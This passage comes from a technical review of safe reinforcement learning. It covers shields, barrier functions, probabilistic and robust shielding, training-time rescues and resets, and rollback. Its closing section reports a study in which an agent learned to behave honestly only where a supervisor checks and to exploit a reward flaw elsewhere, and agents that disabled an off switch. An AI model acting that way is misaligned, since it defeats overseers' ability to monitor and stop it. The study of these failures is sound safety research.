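The first round discards f, where every action leads to the spill. The second discards e, where every action leads to f. The third discards nothing, because the robot can stay off the belt from every cell that remains. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible next states are in the final set. It blocks "down" in b and c, and "right" in d.

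A filter that checked only the next state would let the robot move from d to e, and would then have no safe action to substitute. Hiremath's weights fail at a fork for the same reason.

The calculation uses only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities, and the result holds for any policy. The shield also satisfies both of Alshiekh's requirements. The robot stays in the final set, so it never reaches the spill. Any policy that is certain to avoid the spill must already avoid the discarded cells, so the shield never interferes with it.

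### Braking distances and barriers

A real robot has a position and a speed that vary continuously, so there is no list of cells to discard. Hunt and colleagues give the example of a vehicle approaching an obstacle. It chooses an acceleration a, keeps it for up to T seconds, and can brake at a rate of up to B. Let v be its speed and D its distance from the obstacle, minus an allowance for errors of perception. The shield permits a if

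2BD > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

This means that the distance covered in the next T seconds, plus the distance then needed to stop, must be less than D. At 2 m/s, with B = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, speeding up at 1 m/s² takes 2.69 m of clear floor, holding the speed takes 2 m, and full braking takes 1 m. A robot with less than 1 m left at that speed hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a collision, like a robot on the belt.

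Reachability analysis finds such regions when nobody can derive a formula. Like the grid calculation, it works backwards from the collision to find the states from which no available control can prevent a collision. The usual numerical methods divide the state space into a fine grid. With 100 points for each of six variables, that grid has a trillion points, so the exact calculation is practical only for systems with few variables.

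A control barrier function avoids this by describing a safe region that may be smaller than the largest one. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive inside the region and requires

dh/dt ≥ −kh

for some positive constant k. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. For the braking robot, a suitable h is D − v²/(2B), the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/B), which turns the condition into a limit on acceleration:

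a ≤ B(kh/v − 1)

With k = 1 and the same speed and brakes, the robot may hold its speed at 3 m, must slow down by at least 1 m/s² at 2 m, and must brake fully at 1 m.

The designer must prove that, everywhere in the region, some available control satisfies the condition. For this robot the proof is easy, because full braking keeps h constant. The proof is much harder for a machine with many joints, or one whose motion is partly unknown. The condition also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. A controller that decides only twice a second needs an extra margin, which Hunt's formula provides through the terms in T.

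Hunt's rule is also a simple recovery-based shield. It permits an action if a known backup manoeuvre, here full braking, can still keep the robot safe. Such a shield needs no map of all the safe states, but it blocks any action after which only another manoeuvre, such as swerving, would keep the robot safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, cite 2024 work by Banerjee and colleagues that replaces the fixed backup with a planner that accounts for both safety and the task.

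### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield can enforce its limits by masking, replacement or projection. Masking removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose freely and swaps a forbidden choice for some permitted action. Projection does the same but always uses the nearest permitted action. If the robot in the barrier example tries to speed up at 1 m/s² with 2 m of floor left, projection makes it slow down at 1 m/s², while replacement might make it brake fully.

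Pranger and Könighofer note that masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Replacement works with any algorithm but may bias what the agent learns. The bias depends on which action the algorithm records. Suppose a shield at the junction replaces "short" with "long". If the algorithm records "short", it learns that the short route is worth 5, which is true only with the shield in place. If it records "long", its estimates remain valid without the shield, but its data no longer come from its own policy, and some algorithms require that they do.

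When the algorithm records "short", the two actions look identical, and a trained robot may settle on either. If somebody later removes the shield, a robot that settled on "short" will spill in 30% of its runs. Hunt and colleagues prefer to draw replacements at random because this makes the results of a forbidden action more variable, so the agent will probably learn to avoid that action. Random replacement can't help at the junction, which has only one permitted action. A small penalty for each intervention would make "long" the better choice, but it requires changing the reward as well as the kernel.

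### The best policy behind a shield

Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy in the shielded environment earns exactly as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one, where a safe policy takes only permitted actions.

Such a policy never triggers the shield, so it produces the same transitions and rewards in both environments. Conversely, any policy in the shielded environment can be turned into a safe policy in the original one by spreading the probability it gives to forbidden actions equally over the permitted ones. This leaves the transitions and expected rewards unchanged. The same returns are therefore available in both settings, so the highest returns are equal, and at the junction both are 5.

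They conclude that any learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the original environment will find the best safe policy once the shield is in place. For this to hold, the algorithm must also converge in the shielded environment, a condition their theorem does not state. Algorithms proven to converge in every finite decision process meet that condition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a neural network, which they used in their experiments, has no such general proof.

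The theorem also takes the set of permitted actions as given. If an overcautious model forbids a harmless shortcut, the best permitted policy cannot use it, and the theorem does not account for the lost reward.

The shield's own safety guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- An object detector locates every object that matters for safety to within a known error.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and permitted actions always lead to states with at least one permitted action.
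- The model of the surroundings includes every movement that can really happen.
- The model of the agent's own control includes everything the agent can really do.

Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild. The first seems demanding for a warehouse camera, since ordinary detectors have an average error but no guaranteed maximum. If the camera misses a crate altogether, the shield will let the robot drive into it.

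Their agents learned from images. The researchers trained the detector by pasting one picture of each relevant object onto a background in many positions, and used a theorem prover to derive the check on actions. They compared PPO with and without the shield on four simulated tasks, and report medians over at least four runs:

| Task | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, shielded | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, shielded |
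|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects, avoid others | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control behind another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clear up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The last task is designed to reward collisions. Hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new messes, which the agent earns reward for collecting. The shield blocks this source of reward, yet the shielded agent earned slightly more. But both agents did poorly on the two obstacle tasks, so their nearly equal rewards there don't show that a skilled agent would lose no reward by being shielded. The clearest gain is in cruise control, where the shielded agent earned almost twice as much as the unshielded one.

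### When no action is perfectly safe

If the floor in cells b and c is wet, any move from either cell has a 0.1 probability of sending the robot skidding down onto the belt. The backward calculation discards f, then e and c, then b, because every action in b and c might end on the belt. Only a, d and the goal remain, and there is no safe path from a to the goal. The shield therefore keeps the robot in a and d forever, where it never spills or delivers anything.

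Heck and colleagues found almost the same result in a simulated corridor of 15 cells with slippery patches and a pit. An agent trained only for reward had a 12.5% chance of falling in. The classical shield reduced that to zero by rejecting 98% of the agent's choices.

Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk. The version in Pranger and Könighofer's software defines the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P0(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

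where V(s′) is the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

With δ = 0.1, the robot may move from a to b, because it can turn back at once with only a 0.1 chance of skidding. In b, the shield blocks the move on to c and the goal, because the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. It permits turning back, which has a risk of 0.1. Once back in a, the robot may move to b again. After seven visits to b, the chance that it has ended up on the belt is 52%. If it continues, it will almost certainly spill, and it never reaches the goal, although every action satisfies the limit.

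The limit fails because the shield calculates each risk from the present state, without counting the risk the robot has already taken. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept this weakness to keep the calculation manageable. Their shield would prevent this loop, because it limits the chance of failing to reach a target safely. If that limit is 0.2, the robot may move on from b, which gives a 0.81 chance of safe arrival, but may not turn back, which lowers the chance to 0.73. The total risk over a run can still exceed the limit if the robot takes an optional risk, survives and later takes another.

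Heck and colleagues showed that a shield can fail when it limits the extra risk of each action. In a power-management task, an agent trained for reward had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state, and they wanted at most 1%. The shield blocked no actions, so the chance stayed at 47.9%.

Looking only a certain number of steps ahead causes a related problem. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a crossroads, where the agent commits itself to one of two roads for 100 steps and the more rewarding road is dangerous. In their "gravity" task, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. These are the final policies' average rewards and their chances of an unsafe episode, over 100 repetitions:

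| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads task, a lookahead of 75 steps was no better than having no shield, while one of 100 steps removed the danger but reduced the reward by nearly half. In the gravity task, safety improved more gradually with longer lookaheads, but going from 100 steps to 200 prevented only another 2.5 unsafe episodes per hundred and eliminated most of the remaining reward.

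### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Alshiekh's two requirements can conflict once a designer tolerates some risk. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small environment in which no shield can satisfy both.

Suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to aisle 1 or aisle 2 with equal probability. Each aisle has a spill that the robot can drive through or go round, and the risk of driving through one is limited to 0.5 per run. A policy that drives through the spill in only one of the aisles has a risk of 0.5, so it is safe whichever aisle that is. The shield must allow both of these policies, which means permitting the robot to drive through the spill in either aisle. This also permits a policy that drives through in both, which has a risk of 1. The shield can't distinguish this policy from the safe ones, because in any one run it observes what the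 robot does in only one aisle.

A shield therefore has to assume something about how the robot would have behaved in the aisle it didn't enter. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behavior there, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the least safe. The optimistic shield allows every safe policy but can let the robot exceed the limit, while the pessimistic shield keeps the robot within the limit but was overly cautious in their tests.

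Their more useful proposal is to decide in advance which risks to permit. The shield might allow the spill in aisle 1 and forbid it in aisle 2. They call this shield saturated if it can't permit anything more without breaking the limit. Their online version begins by permitting only the safest actions. After each run, it adds each choice the agent proposed to the permitted set if the worst policy allowed by the enlarged set would still meet the limit.

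The shield has to wait until the run is over before adding permissions. If it could add them during the run, it would allow the spill in aisle 1 on a run that went to aisle 1, and the spill in aisle 2 on a run that went to aisle 2. Either permission would be safe alone, but with both, a robot would spill on its first run whichever aisle the dispatcher sent it to.

These are results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the chance of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield let through.

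| Task and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Limit on each step | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |

The online shield stayed within the limit in all three and was less restrictive than the classical one. It did less well with agents that chose at random. With such an agent on the drone task and the limit at 0.2, it let through 72% of choices, no more than the classical shield. The limit on each step let through 84% and kept the overall risk at 0.052, though with no guarantee. The online shield is also slower. In the four test models (the largest had 87,000 states), it handled 700 to 1,800 queries a second, against 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield.

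Hiremath's environment leaves routes open at first and closes them as harm accumulates, whereas the online shield initially blocks nearly all routes and opens them after checking them against a model. Both change with experience, but only the shield can avoid the first accident, and only because someone has supplied the model.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid the conflict between the two requirements by having the agent state, along with each action, the risk budget it assigns to each possible next state. The expected budget after the step may not exceed the present budget, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, so a harmful state always receives a budget of 1.

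With two aisles and a budget of 0.5, the agent could assign 1 to one aisle and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both. The shield then has the information it lacked before about what the robot has committed to in the other aisle. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every policy their shield permits is safe and every safe policy has a permitted counterpart with nearly the same return.

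The budget also ends the loop on the wet floor. Suppose the robot starts in a with a budget of 0.2. If it goes to b and moves on, the 0.1 chance of landing on the belt uses 0.1 of the budget. Dividing the remaining 0.1 by the 0.9 chance of reaching c gives a budget of 0.111 there, enough for the final move with its risk of 0.1. If the robot turns back at b instead, it arrives in a with 0.111, which allows one more visit to b but not a crossing. After turning back a second time it has 0.012 left, so the shield keeps it off the wet floor. The total risk is 0.19 whether the robot crosses or turns back twice.

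### Shields for a floor nobody has measured

All these calculations use the probability of a skid. Someone who doesn't know it has to estimate it, and the estimate can be too low. If the true probability is 0.1, there is about a 6% chance of seeing five or fewer skids in 100 trials, which gives an estimate of 0.05 or less. A shield that used this estimate would put the risk of crossing to the goal below 0.1, when it is really 0.19.

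Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate an interval for each probability and require safety even in the worst case. With ten skids in 100 trials, a 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. At the upper end, crossing has a risk of 32%, so a shield with a limit of 0.2 would forbid it, although the true risk is within the limit. With 2,000 skids in 20,000 trials, the upper end falls to 10.4% and the worst-case risk to just under 0.2. (In practice the intervals have to be wider, because they must cover every transition in the model at once.)

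The experiments took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state of a simulator, in two versions each of three tasks. Shields built on plain estimates often broke the limit when samples were few. The worst-case shields stayed within the limit but earned less reward, though their reward approached that of a shield with perfect knowledge as the samples increased. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit.

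The case for safety rests on the proof, since these tests provide little evidence about the guarantee itself. Each evaluation used 15 episodes with three random seeds, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18%. The proof that little return is lost may not fully apply to the experiments, which used a heuristic to divide the budget.

Sampling every action in every state also means trying the dangerous ones, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a warehouse floor. Brorholt and colleagues therefore build the shield while the agent is learning. They assume that the possible transitions are known and count how often each one occurs. Every 1,000 episodes, they recalculate the intervals and the shield. The counts carry over between episodes, so this shield is a form of environmental memory that records how the environment behaves and not only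 where harm occurred.

A cautious shield of this kind can prevent its own improvement, because it blocks actions it has no data on and so keeps the agent from gathering any. To avoid this, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and take a random action from the full set. About five steps in a 100-step episode are unshielded, so the method reduces harm during training but can't rule it out.

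Even so, not knowing the probabilities lowered the reward. In the gravity task, a shield built from the true probabilities gave a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The learned shield was about as safe, with 4% of episodes unsafe, but its reward was only 8.27. With no shield, the reward was 30.35 and 99.2% of episodes were unsafe.

Updating the shield also disrupts learning, because each update changes the transition kernel that the agent faces. In three of the five tasks, rewards fell after updates and recovered as the policy adapted. In a task where the agent must walk around a predator, updating every 250 episodes produced a final policy with a reward of −10.74 and 9.7% unsafe episodes. Updating every 1,500 episodes produced one with a reward of 6.17 and 3.7% unsafe episodes.

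Caution about unknown actions can make an agent less safe. In an aircraft task, the learned shield left 8.3% of episodes unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and visits it often enough to narrow its uncertainty interval. Untried alternatives still have wide intervals, so their worst cases look more dangerous. The shield therefore keeps the agent on the imperfect route.

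Sometimes the agent can't explore and has to learn from records of an earlier policy's actions. Galesloot and colleagues build a shield from the same records. They calculate worst-case intervals, work backwards from the unsafe states and the target, and then exclude the actions the shield forbids while computing the new policy. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally outperformed the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst runs. In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs averaged better than all the unshielded runs together, at every dataset size.

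In the Frozen Lake task, the agent crosses a grid with holes. When data were scarce, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal, just as the classical shield kept the robot in states a and d. With more data, the shielded policies earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones.

A shield still needs a model, and until recently it also took a lot of programming. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, lets a researcher build a shield in Python and attach it to a standard training environment with a few lines of code. They also supply grid worlds that generate their own safety models. In one, the agent walks past lava on a slippery cliff, and they set δ to 0.01 or 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in, while the unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in. In another, an opponent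 patrols the grid, and the shield assumes that the opponent will always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and stay clear of the opponent, which the unshielded agent never managed. These results are averages over five runs.

For other environments, the user still has to write the model. The software also stores each of the model's states individually, so it only works for small state spaces. A grid with one robot fits easily, but a warehouse with 20 robots, each in one of 100 places, has up to 10^40 arrangements.

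## Rescues and resets during training

Some safeguards can only work while an agent is learning. Motion-capture equipment in a laboratory can help prevent a drone from hitting a wall, but the drone will later fly in places without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) compares such safeguards to training wheels on a bicycle, which prevent falls but eventually hold the child back. A temporary safeguard must keep the agent safe during training and, unlike a permanent shield, also prepare it to act safely without the safeguard.

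### Moving the agent out of trigger states

In their method, a supervisor watches for trigger states and moves the agent to safety whenever it enters one. Write T(s′ | s) for the probability that the supervisor moves the agent from s to s′. During training the kernel is

P(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s) if s is a trigger state

P(s′ | s, a) = P0(s′ | s, a) otherwise

In a trigger state, the agent's action has no effect, and it receives no reward for that step. The agent doesn't see which states are triggers.

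The agent causes no harm during training if the trigger states include every harmful state and no action taken outside them can lead directly to a harmful state. On the warehouse floor with the conveyor belt, f and the spill are enough as trigger states, since the belt reaches the spill only through f. The shield also had to keep the robot off e, but a supervisor who can lift the robot off the belt needs to watch only the last cell.

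Let κ be the chance of harm per run that the designer will accept once the supervisor is gone. During training, the agent must keep its expected number of rescues per run below τ and its expected number of visits to harmful states below κ′. Turchetta and colleagues prove that if τ + κ′ ≤ κ, every policy that meets the training limits also meets the limit κ without supervision. This holds because the supervised and unsupervised environments behave identically until the agent first enters a trigger state or a harmful state. An unsupervised agent can't come to harm without entering one of these states, and the chance of entering one is at most τ + κ′.

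Suppose that, at the junction, the supervisor catches the robot at the edge of the spill and puts it back where it started. The short route is then worth 8.57 instead of 6, because the robot can keep trying until it succeeds. Without a limit on rescues, it always takes the short route, and it spills on 30% of its runs once the supervisor leaves. With a limit of τ = 0.1, it can take the short route only about 30% of the time, and it spills on 9.1% of its runs after the supervisor leaves.

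The guarantee covers only policies that meet the limits. The agents learn to meet them through Lagrange multipliers, which can take a while to settle, and training may end before they do.

### Frozen Lake

The supervisor in these experiments doesn't need to know how to do the agent's task, or even what the agent earns reward for. It has a fixed set of interventions and switches from one to the next when the agent's average return rises above one threshold and its rate of rescues falls below another. The researchers call the resulting sequence a curriculum. They tuned the order and the thresholds by training one agent after another, each time trying settings that looked promising given the earlier results.

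This version of Frozen Lake is a ten-by-ten grid with many patches of dangerous water. The agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Two gentle interventions trigger one or two cells from the water, return the agent to where it was one step earlier, and allow 0.1 rescues. A harsh intervention triggers one cell from the water, returns the agent to the start, and allows no rescues.

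The researchers then tested the agents without supervision:

| Supervision during training | Falls during training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,075.6 | 76.8% |
| Gentle, one cell away | 0 | 85.0% |
| Gentle, two cells away | 0 | 82.7% |
| Harsh | 0 | 0% |
| Earlier curriculum method | 0 | 57.4% |
| Tuned curriculum | 0 | 96.0% |

Under the gentle resets, the agents found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that are final in the real environment. Under the harsh reset, they didn't explore enough to find the goal at all. The tuned curriculum began with a gentle reset and switched to the harsh one once the agent knew where the goal was. The earlier method had to try the interventions again with each new agent, which used up training time.

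Supervision also helped the agents learn. Even with gentle resets throughout, the supervised agents did better than the unsupervised ones, which fell in about once every 36 steps.

The table's zero for the tuned curriculum excludes any falls during the tests used to tune it. Tuning took 30 agents, and the researchers scored each one at the end of its training in the original lake, with no supervisor. The theory provides for a safe test environment, but the experiments didn't use one.

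A curriculum can also change the safety constraint instead of the transition kernel. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start training with a very strict safety budget and loosen it towards the intended one, tightening it again if costs rise. Their experiments suggest that this can make training safer. But the method doesn't include rescues, and they consider it nearly impossible for an agent without a model of its environment to avoid every violation this way.

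### Lunar Lander

In the second experiment, the agent lands a spacecraft on rugged ground that changes with every episode. The agent observes its coordinates but not its height above the ground, so the only reliably safe place to land is a flat pad in the middle. If the craft leaves a funnel-shaped region above the pad, or comes down over the pad too fast or too tilted, the supervisor rescues it by stopping it in a safe position. One intervention uses a narrow funnel and the other a wide one.

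| Supervision during training | Training failures | Success afterwards | Failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

Agents trained in the narrow funnel had the fewest failures during training but the most afterwards. The narrow funnel makes the pad easy to find, but it keeps the agent out of large parts of the space it may later drift into. The wide funnel is closer to real conditions, but agents learn slowly in it. Starting with a narrow funnel and then widening it gave nearly the same success rate as unsupervised training, with about one eight-hundredth of the training failures.

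The gap in success between those two may be noise. When the researchers tuned the curriculum three times with different random seeds, success averaged 89.2% with the curriculum and 88.5% without supervision. But if the 2.6-point gap in failures after training is real, it matters for an agent that will be used for a long time. The curriculum avoided 1,227 failures in training, and at 2.6 extra failures per hundred landings, the extra failures would cancel that benefit after about 47,000 landings.

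Tuning a curriculum takes many agents, so the method would be of little use if each new agent design needed its own curriculum. The researchers reused the Lander curriculum for agents with noisy sensors and for agents with a smaller network. The agents with noisy sensors succeeded 86.7% of the time, with 2.95 training failures, and those with the smaller network succeeded 92.2% of the time, with 2.2 training failures. Both success rates were close to those of unsupervised agents of the same design, which had well over a thousand training failures.

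### Ending the run with a penalty

Early termination ends the run at a rescue, so the agent gets no second chance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses it to turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. When the agent proposes an action that is too dangerous, a backup policy takes over and steers the real robot to safety, but the training data record the proposed action as leading to a final state with a penalty of 1. The agent therefore learns in a surrogate environment without safety constraints, where any standard learning algorithm can be used.

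The rule compares the proposed action with what the backup policy would do. Let q(s, a) be the estimated chance of harm if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on, and q(s, μ) the chance if the backup policy μ acts at once. Both estimates use the discount factor γ. The backup policy takes over if

q(s, a) − q(s, μ) > η

where η is a small threshold. Where the backup policy is no safer than the agent's own choice, the rule does nothing. A rule based on q(s, a) alone would keep intervening there to no purpose.

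The moment of intervention makes a large difference at the junction, where the long route is worth 5:

| Rescue during training | Value of short route | Route learned | Chance of spill after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | short | 0.3 |
| At the edge of the spill, back to the junction | 8.57 | short | 0.3 |
| At the edge of the spill, run ends with a penalty of 1 | 5.7 | short | 0.3 |
| On choosing "short", run ends with a penalty of 1 | −1 | long | 0 |

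If the run ends only when the robot reaches the spill, the designer must again guess how large the penalty for harm should be, because the robot is penalized on only three runs in ten. If the run ends as soon as the robot chooses "short", it is penalized every time and a small penalty is enough. This works because the long route has a positive value, which the robot loses when the run ends early. If the long route took 15 steps, it would be worth −5, and the robot would choose "short" to end the run. Wagener and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards are never negative.

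They also bound what can go wrong after the backup policy is removed. Let the learned policy fall short of the best return in the surrogate environment by at most ε, and let σ allow for errors in the estimate q. Then

chance of harm ≤ q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

loss of return ≤ 2F/(1 − γ) + ε

where F is the discounted chance that the policy used for comparison, such as the best safe one, would have triggered the rule. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the small allowances on each step can add up to a 0.1 chance of harm.

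In practice, ε is the more worrying term. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. A policy within 1 of the best is excellent by the usual standards, yet an ε of 1 makes the bound on harm useless. A larger penalty helps because the last term in the first bound is really ε divided by the penalty, but it also raises the possible loss of return.

### A safe training record and an unsafe agent

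The method also requires the rule to be what Wagener and colleagues call "partial", meaning that in every state where it blocks some action, it leaves another one open. Without this condition, a corridor could give a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and end at a ledge where the rule blocks every action. A robot that walks to the ledge earns 10, loses 1 to the penalty and ends with 9. If the only alternative earns nothing, walking to the ledge is the best policy in training, and the robot will go over the ledge once the safeguard is removed.

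The researchers saw a similar result with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, which earns reward for speed and must keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule predicted that height one step ahead and intervened near the limits. Robots trained with this rule never broke the constraint during training, but were consistently unsafe once it was removed. Robots trained with a second rule, which planned several steps ahead, were safe both during training and after the rule was removed. The researchers think the simple rule probably intervened too late, in states where every available action was already blocked. This explanation is an inference from the theory, and the experiment used only eight random seeds.

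Turchetta's trigger states have the same weakness because the supervisor overrides every action there, so a fixed penalty might not keep the agent away from them. The limit on rescues does keep the agent away, because its multiplier can continue to rise.

### Agents that reset themselves

When a training run ends, a physical robot stays where it stopped, and someone has to return it to its starting point. Researchers have tried to avoid this labour by training a second policy to bring the robot back, so that it alternates between doing the task and undoing it. One such method, Leave No Trace, checks whether the robot has returned and calls a person if it hasn't.

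Such a policy can't undo everything. For example, a robot arm may be unable to reach an object it has pushed off the table. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues train an agent to recognise these irreversible states and ask for a reset only when it is in one. A person has to label some past states as reversible or not, but the method needs few labels. The object stays on the floor until help comes, so the labeller can find when it fell by binary search, which takes about 15 labels for a record of 30,000 steps. On hard manipulation tasks, the agent needed around 100 interventions in three million steps, while earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many.

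These figures measure the work of supervising the robot. They are a poor measure of harm, because the person steps in only after the object has fallen. This is acceptable for a plastic block, but with a glass of acid, the supervisor would have to step in before it fell.

### Undoing a step

Software can sometimes return exactly to an earlier state. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) adds such a rollback to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for each state and action. If the result of a step is much worse than the agent estimated, the agent still updates the table but returns to its previous state.

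They tested this on two small grid tasks, over 100,000 episodes each. In one, the agent walks along a cliff and loses 100 points for every fall. In the other, a taxi loses 10 points for picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place.

| Average per episode | Ordinary Q-learning | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff: falls | 2.209 | 0.0037 |
| Cliff: rollbacks | – | 3.4 |
| Cliff: steps | 181 | 183 |
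| Cliff: return | −399.8 | −179.8 |
| Taxi: illegal actions | 110.2 | 0.07 |
| Taxi: rollbacks | – | 111.5 |
| Taxi: deliveries | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Taxi: return | −1,652.9 | −567.1 |

The rollbacks account for almost the whole gain. Rollback alone did slightly better than the full method, while the other main component alone, a penalty on steps that seem hard to reverse, did worse than ordinary Q-learning.

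The taxi made about as many rollbacks as the ordinary agent made illegal actions, so it probably tried illegal actions just as often and the rollbacks erased them. The cliff returns also suggest this. Both can be reproduced from the other figures by subtracting 1 for each ordinary step, 100 for each fall that wasn't rolled back and nothing for a step that was. The agent with rollbacks walked just as far as the ordinary agent but wasn't penalized for the falls it rolled back.

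The averages also do not describe trained agents. The shortest safe path along the cliff takes 13 steps, and Q-learning normally finds a short path within a few hundred episodes, yet both agents averaged more than 180 steps. Sorstkins and colleagues call the episodes "independent", which may mean each one started with a blank table.

The protection wears off as the agent learns. With the paper's settings, a rollback happens when the result is at least three times as bad as the estimate, and each fall moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. A new agent expects −1, and a fall gives about −101. After four falls from the same spot, the estimate is about −35. Three times that is about −106, so a fifth fall is not bad enough to trigger a rollback. By then the agent will usually prefer another action, but it still acts at random on a tenth of its steps, so it can still fall. Triggering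 rollbacks at a fixed size of loss would avoid this problem.

Rollback also requires that the damage can be undone, which is possible in a simulator or a database transaction but not when a robot has fallen off a cliff.

### What the agent learns about its supervisor

An agent trained under supervision may learn to rely on the supervision, avoid it or get around it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that which of these it learns depends on the learning algorithm. They study decision problems in which a supervisor, a fault or a filter may change the agent's chosen action before it is executed. The change may depend on the agent's whole policy, so a supervisor could inspect how the agent would act in other states before letting it proceed.

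They compare four algorithms. Q-learning rates an executed action by its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not a supervisor would allow that best action. Virtual Sarsa instead uses the value of the action that the agent's own policy would choose next. Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that is executed next, after any change. Evolution strategies try variants of the whole policy and keep those that score well, judging them only by total reward.

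Langlois and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. When Empirical Sarsa converges, its policy accounts for interference with future actions but not with the present one, whereas a policy with the highest total reward accounts for both.

In the main test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but is placed in the other 10% of the time. In either, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest work is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 higher in each. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The returns below follow from these rewards.

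| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave these results. An agent that behaved well everywhere would have earned a return of 1.8. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents with the worst return because they get caught every time, which reveals the flaw in the reward.

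Ignoring changes to its actions can also lead an agent to behave badly. In another test, the agent can disable an off switch that a supervisor might use to stop it. In a third, it can drink whisky, which makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer can get safe behaviour in both tests by choosing which actions to record. If the data contain the action that the agent chose before the whisky changed it, the effect looks like part of the environment, and Q-learning learns not to drink.

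For resets, it matters whether a safeguard counts as a change to the action or to the transition kernel. Turchetta's resets change the kernel for any learner, since they move the agent whatever it does. Q-learning's value estimates would fully reflect these resets, and the agent would learn to use the second chances that a gentle reset provides. Q-learning is unaffected by a supervisor only when the supervisor replaces actions.

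Even there, the proof requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state. The shield that replaces "short" with "long" at the junction breaks this condition. Q-learning updates its estimate only for "long", and its estimate for "short" stays at its initial value. If that value was 0, the robot takes the long route after someone removes the shield. If it was 10, the robot has been proposing the short route all along and now takes it. The penalty in Wagener's surrogate environment avoids this, because the robot learns a low value for "short" without taking it.

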